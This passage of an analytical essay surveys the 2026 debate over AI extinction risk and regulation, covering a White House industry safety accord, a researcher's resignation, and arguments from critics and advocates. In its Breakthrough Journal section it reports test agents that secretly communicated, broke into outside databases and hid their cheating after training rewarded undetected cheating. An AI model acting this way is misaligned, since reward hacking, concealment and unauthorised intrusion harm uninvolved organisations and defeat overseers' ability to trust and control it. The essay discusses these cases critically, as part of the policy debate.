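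Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* described four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

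The table puts the six questions about a safety measure to each of these proposals.

| Question | July letter | Amodei's three steps | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The US government, with other countries | Frontier companies, then governments | Six companies |
| What do they do? | Develop tools for slowing AI down | Admit evaluators, agree on limits, negotiate with rivals | Set up controls, audits and board oversight |
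| What triggers it? | Work on the tools starts now; their use is left open | Evaluators start at once; limits need an agreement | Training or deploying a frontier model |
| How is it checked? | Not stated | By evaluators inside each company | By internal teams, outside auditors and a board committee |
| What does it cost? | Public money and effort; no delay yet | Slower progress, perhaps by a year or two | Staff and audit fees; no agreed slowdown |
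| What would end it? | Not stated | For each model, evaluators confirm that the company has made it safe enough | Nothing stated; a company can withdraw, or a law may replace it |

The accord is less vague than the letter because it gives the companies definite tasks. Its main weakness is that auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass with weak controls. Stuart Russell and his colleagues had drawn the same distinction, between verification and validity, in their research agenda. Business Standard's *US AI accord* added that the accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing.

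Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, had objected to self-policing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that competition was making AI more dangerous and that the industry needed regulation. But he did not want Amodei to decide how fast everyone should go, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

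### Coxon's resignation

Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030 is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but called Anthropic a "more responsible player", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*.

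An interviewer then pressed Coxon to explain how AI would end humanity, and critics called his answer vague. He said "the classic example is, like, synthesizing a new virus", or an attack on critical infrastructure through "some sort of hacking spree", according to GZERO Media.

The criticism is partly fair. Coxon named two kinds of attack but did not explain how either would kill everyone. A hacking spree that cut off electricity for weeks could kill many people and still leave billions alive. One defence is that nobody can predict the methods of a much more intelligent opponent. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner knows that his opponent is a grandmaster, whereas Coxon's critics doubted that anyone would build a superintelligence by 2030. Someone who gives such an early date should be able to say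 what AI systems would have to do by then and what would show that they were getting close.

Coxon's statement about his colleagues is easier to check, and it was too sweeping. He could accurately have said "some of the people building AI." Hubinger clearly took the danger seriously, but his 10% estimate implies only about 4% by the end of 2030 if the risk is spread evenly over ten years. The July letter did not mention extinction, and most employees of the leading companies had not signed it.

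### Philip Ball: a myth that serves the industry

The science writer Philip Ball, in *Prospect*, thought journalists had asked too little about where these beliefs came from. He argued that Silicon Valley had spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and had come to believe it. The myth implies that machines made by such geniuses must be especially dangerous. Ball thought people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both advertise the awesome power of AI. The story also draws on a long tradition that includes *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's 1920 play about factory-made workers who wipe out humanity.

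Ball was concerned about job losses, stolen creative work, the energy used by data centres, disinformation and the power of AI companies. He also accepted that malicious people might use AI to help make biological weapons. He quoted Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who warned against designing regulations "around a future fantasy" and losing sight of "where the real power lies".

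Ball explains convincingly why interviewers defer to AI researchers, but the history he tells is evidence against part of his explanation. He mentions the warnings of Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom had an AI product to sell, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. The industry did not invent the fear, though it may have used it. A belief can also be true even if it flatters the people who hold it. Hoes and Gilardi had found little sign of distraction in individual readers, but Stilgoe's point concerns regulators.

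Reed Albergotti had concluded in 2025 that Amodei and Jack Clark were not faking their fear. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) warned that blindly believing people who say AI could kill everyone means missing real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. The two views are consistent, because a sincere person can still direct attention to the wrong danger.

### Ian Bremmer: real harms without extinction

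Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs GZERO Media, told readers to keep saving for retirement. He expected AI to cause crises that could bring panic and even deaths but would not end civilisation. Anthropic had recently disclosed that its AI was used by Iran to attack American ships and by China to surveil the Uyghur minority. Bremmer also feared a wave of hacking, since AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in the old code behind many websites. He thought such dangers should lead to "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers".

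He gave three reasons for doubting the larger claim: Coxon and others had been vague about how the end would come, AI systems were still not better than most people at most tasks, and earlier technologies, from the printing press to radio, had caused panics that look foolish today. The second reason is weak against Amodei and Coxon, who were mainly worried about systems that did not exist yet. The third depends on a selected list of technologies, as such comparisons usually do.

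Bremmer also suspected commercial motives, though he allowed that some of the concern was legitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares while spending enormous sums on data centres, much of it borrowed. He argued that talk of all-powerful models excites investors, and that an agreed slowdown would help companies that were struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough. Such motives give outsiders a reason to check what the executives say about the danger, but the executives could still be right.

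He wanted an independent global body to deal with systemic risks from AI as central banks do for the financial system, which went further than anything in the White House Accord. He expected little progress because both Washington and Beijing were determined to win. Someone can therefore dismiss the risk of extinction and still support very ambitious international regulation, since lesser dangers can also cross borders.

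### Trump: "negative forces" and a "hoax"

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wrote online that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and that all AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President". He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and called people who proposed regulation traitors and leakers.

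The best argument in these statements is about China. Trump believed that whoever wins in AI wins altogether, so the United States could lose its security if a slowdown bound only American companies. Amodei took this seriously enough to make preserving America's lead part of his plan. But the argument is about who would benefit from a slowdown, and is no reason to think the danger is imaginary.

"Hoax" is a stronger charge than alarmism because it implies that people are giving warnings they know to be false. Trump offered no evidence of that. Sixteen days after his remarks in Ireland, he signed an accord under which companies must ensure their models do not hack other systems. He could consistently believe that AI may hack a company but will never take over the world. Even so, the accord treats some loss of control as a real problem, and several of the people warning about it signed the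 accord with him.

### The cartel charge

Other critics thought Amodei and Altman wanted a cartel. Dossier, a partisan newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, argued that the plan would impose impossibly high compliance costs on smaller competitors and let the leading companies "pull the ladder up behind them". It added that the outside evaluators would share the companies' views. It reported that Vice President Vance had called the companies' request for regulation a possible "Trojan horse", and that Huang had dismissed the warnings as "made up".

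David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, but Amodei's second step gave critics better grounds for that charge. If the two leading AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, they can save money on training and keep their lead at their customers' expense. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. Amodei admitted that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and a signatory of the July letter also mentioned antitrust problems.

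An agreement among competitors can still serve the public, as when rival airlines all accept the same safety inspections. Whether it does depends on who sets the limits, whether a newcomer can meet them, and whether outsiders can see that the companies use the extra time to make their models safer. Companies would find it harder to exploit limits set by a public authority, which supports Karpf's view that governments should set the pace. The first step, letting inspectors in, also requires no agreement to improve models more slowly, and companies accused of running a cartel would gain little from it.

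Dossier also claimed that the plan amounted to unilateral disarmament, although Amodei wanted to keep chips from China and to negotiate limits that others would observe too.

### Who was behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out where the criticism was coming from. He collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warned about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, one of the organisations that might supply Amodei's evaluators, or argued that existing liability laws made new regulation unnecessary.

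All nine were old, and each rose sharply just after Coxon's resignation, which had received 173 million views. Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to an overlapping network with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. The network included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, two industry-affiliated advocacy groups (Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action) and the *All-In* podcast. The White House shared a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

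Johnston concluded that the critics were themselves running a concerted campaign for interested parties, which is what they accused their targets of doing. He acknowledged that well-funded groups also spread warnings about AI and deserve scepticism.

Johnston's evidence is enough to show that people with a financial or political interest took a prominent part, but it is much weaker on how large that part was. He found the posts by searching for chosen keywords and then studied accounts that were promoting the attacks, so his collection cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. The AI tools he used to help collect posts may have missed some or included irrelevant ones, and sorting the posts into nine categories required judgement. Johnston campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so he too has a stake in the answer.

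The sudden rise in hostile posts could have come from a coordinated campaign or from thousands of people independently reacting to the same famous resignation. If all discussion of AI grew tenfold that week, hostile posts could also have grown tenfold without anyone organising them. Identically worded messages, payments or shared instructions would be better evidence of coordination than the timing. Some frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, including the health commentator Mike Adams and, on the left, Jim Stewartson, who dismissed fears about safety as industry hype.

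Proof of a paid campaign would not refute the arguments, because whether existing liability laws are enough does not depend on who paid for the post.

### Pinker and Alexander

In October the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about AI in public letters. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate out of frustration with Pinker's social media posts. Pinker declined, saying debates were confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. He denied having made personal attacks, gave four arguments against fears of superintelligence, and invited a reply.

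Alexander answered Pinker's arguments before insulting him, so readers can judge his answers apart from the insults. He called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels.

Pinker's first argument was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising until it becomes omniscience. He wrote that any real system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

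Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word is imprecise at the edges. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on very different tests. Ren and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they measured models' capability in order to detect safetywashing. Alexander also mentioned a joke paper from 2017 that "proved" machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake may be longer than a man and a bubble may have a larger surface, but a cruise ship is bigger than both.

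He then turned to Pinker's record. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. People who accuse safety advocates of crying wolf should also count the reassurances that turned out to be wrong.

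Alexander has the better argument about whether intelligence can be compared at all, but he answers Pinker's point about experiments less well. Even a brilliant chemist needs a laboratory to find out which of a thousand compounds cures a disease, although she may choose a better fifty to test first. High scores on many tests do not show how quickly a machine could overcome such limits, and that speed matters a great deal to anyone who fears a sudden takeover. Alexander accepted that improvement would eventually level off, but saw no good reason to expect that just below human ability.

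A reader can check the trophy forecast without knowing whether Pinker behaved honourably or anything else about either man's character. Calling one side doomers or the other dishonourable would not change the result.

### The case for nearer remedies

In November the Breakthrough Journal published a more detailed case against talk of extinction, written by two long-standing defenders of technological progress. They claimed no expertise in computer science, but years of criticising apocalyptic claims in the environmental movement had taught them to examine each path to disaster closely. They argued that when people do this, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies needed are "much closer at hand" and less sweeping than either side supposes.

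The essayists began with the break-ins. In the best-known case, agents had communicated secretly, broken into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The essayists saw little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition. During training, the agents were rewarded for undetected cheating, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. Their developer then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off.

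The remedies that follow from this explanation are fairly modest. Developers could look harder for cheating during training, secure their test environments and limit the resources available to an agent. None of this requires agreement about machine consciousness or the end of the world. Much of it would also fit the first layer of the White House Accord.

However, the explanation is less reassuring than the essayists supposed. When an agent learns to cheat and hide it because training rewarded the result, that is reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described in 2016. Researchers can worry about it without assuming that the machine has a will of its own, because a much more capable system that learned the same habits by accident would be just as dangerous.

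The essayists also called the idea of misalignment "incoherent", because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a biological weapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. They added that humanity has no single will for a machine to follow, since armies build AI weapons to kill. They are right that people often use the word loosely, but researchers can call the first problem misuse and the second misalignment. People can also tell that Russell's dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner is failing its owner without settling what humanity wants.

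They compared the tests that led to the break-ins to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find its faults. They found no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models sold with reasonable safeguards. But a test pilot accepts the danger and flies away from crowds, whereas these agents attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part. Safeguards on the finished product come too late to prevent harm a model does during testing.

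Their strongest point is that policies against catastrophes don't have to wait until experts agree about extinction. They cited a 2025 RAND study that ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are not enough usable warheads, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. No sensible government would ignore that danger just because some people would survive. Nearer remedies may be enough for a system that people can repair after it fails, but Amodei wanted to slow down because he feared that systems would soon improve too fast for people to do that.

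### Wang's warning and the calls for a ban

In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. He warned that humanity could lose control of systems that improve themselves, and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thought a good outcome was possible if the whole industry took "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'".

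Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang "offers no solution" beyond a feeble call to proceed thoughtfully. Fithian's alternative, quoted in Common Dreams, was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international.

Critics had often made the same complaint about people who feared AI, but Fithian made it because he wanted a halt, which he considered the obvious solution. The complaint is fairer to Wang than it would have been to Hinton in 2023. Someone who warns of a danger he is helping to cause should say what he will do about it, and Wang, who ran Meta's Superintelligence Labs, could have said whether his lab would slow down.

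Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would prohibit the development and use of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations were in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. After Wang's post, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass these measures along with a moratorium on data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari said the matter could not wait until 2027.

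The bill is more definite than the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence because it names who would act and gives the pause an end condition. But it faces Dean Ball's old objection that a law has to define what it bans. Trump had made this more awkward on the day of the accord by ordering federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. A ban on "superintelligence" could now sound like a ban on every chatbot. An American law also could not stop a Chinese laboratory, so supporters would still need the international deal that Fithian wanted.

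In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits were great, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposed legislation based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

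In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported much of this but doubted that it would constrain anyone enough. He warned that companies could write risk reports that satisfied the law without revealing much, and that audits would achieve little without consequences for failure. He also reported that evaluators were not getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, because the companies wanted to protect their trade secrets. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei’s opposition depends on China and how much on his confidence that companies can make AI safe.

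On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency". A sceptical columnist at TechCentral.ie had seen no convincing evidence that superintelligence would wipe out life, but thought people should worry about competent AI whether or not it was conscious. He did not regard the warnings of Hinton and Stuart Russell as corporate propaganda, although companies had also found that talk of doom could help sell their products.

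Recent advances had raised fears that AI could soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments. The National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence agency, called the developments "a significant threat". OpenAI, Anthropic, Cloudflare, Alphabet and others published an open letter urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Organisations can follow that advice regardless of their views on superintelligence.
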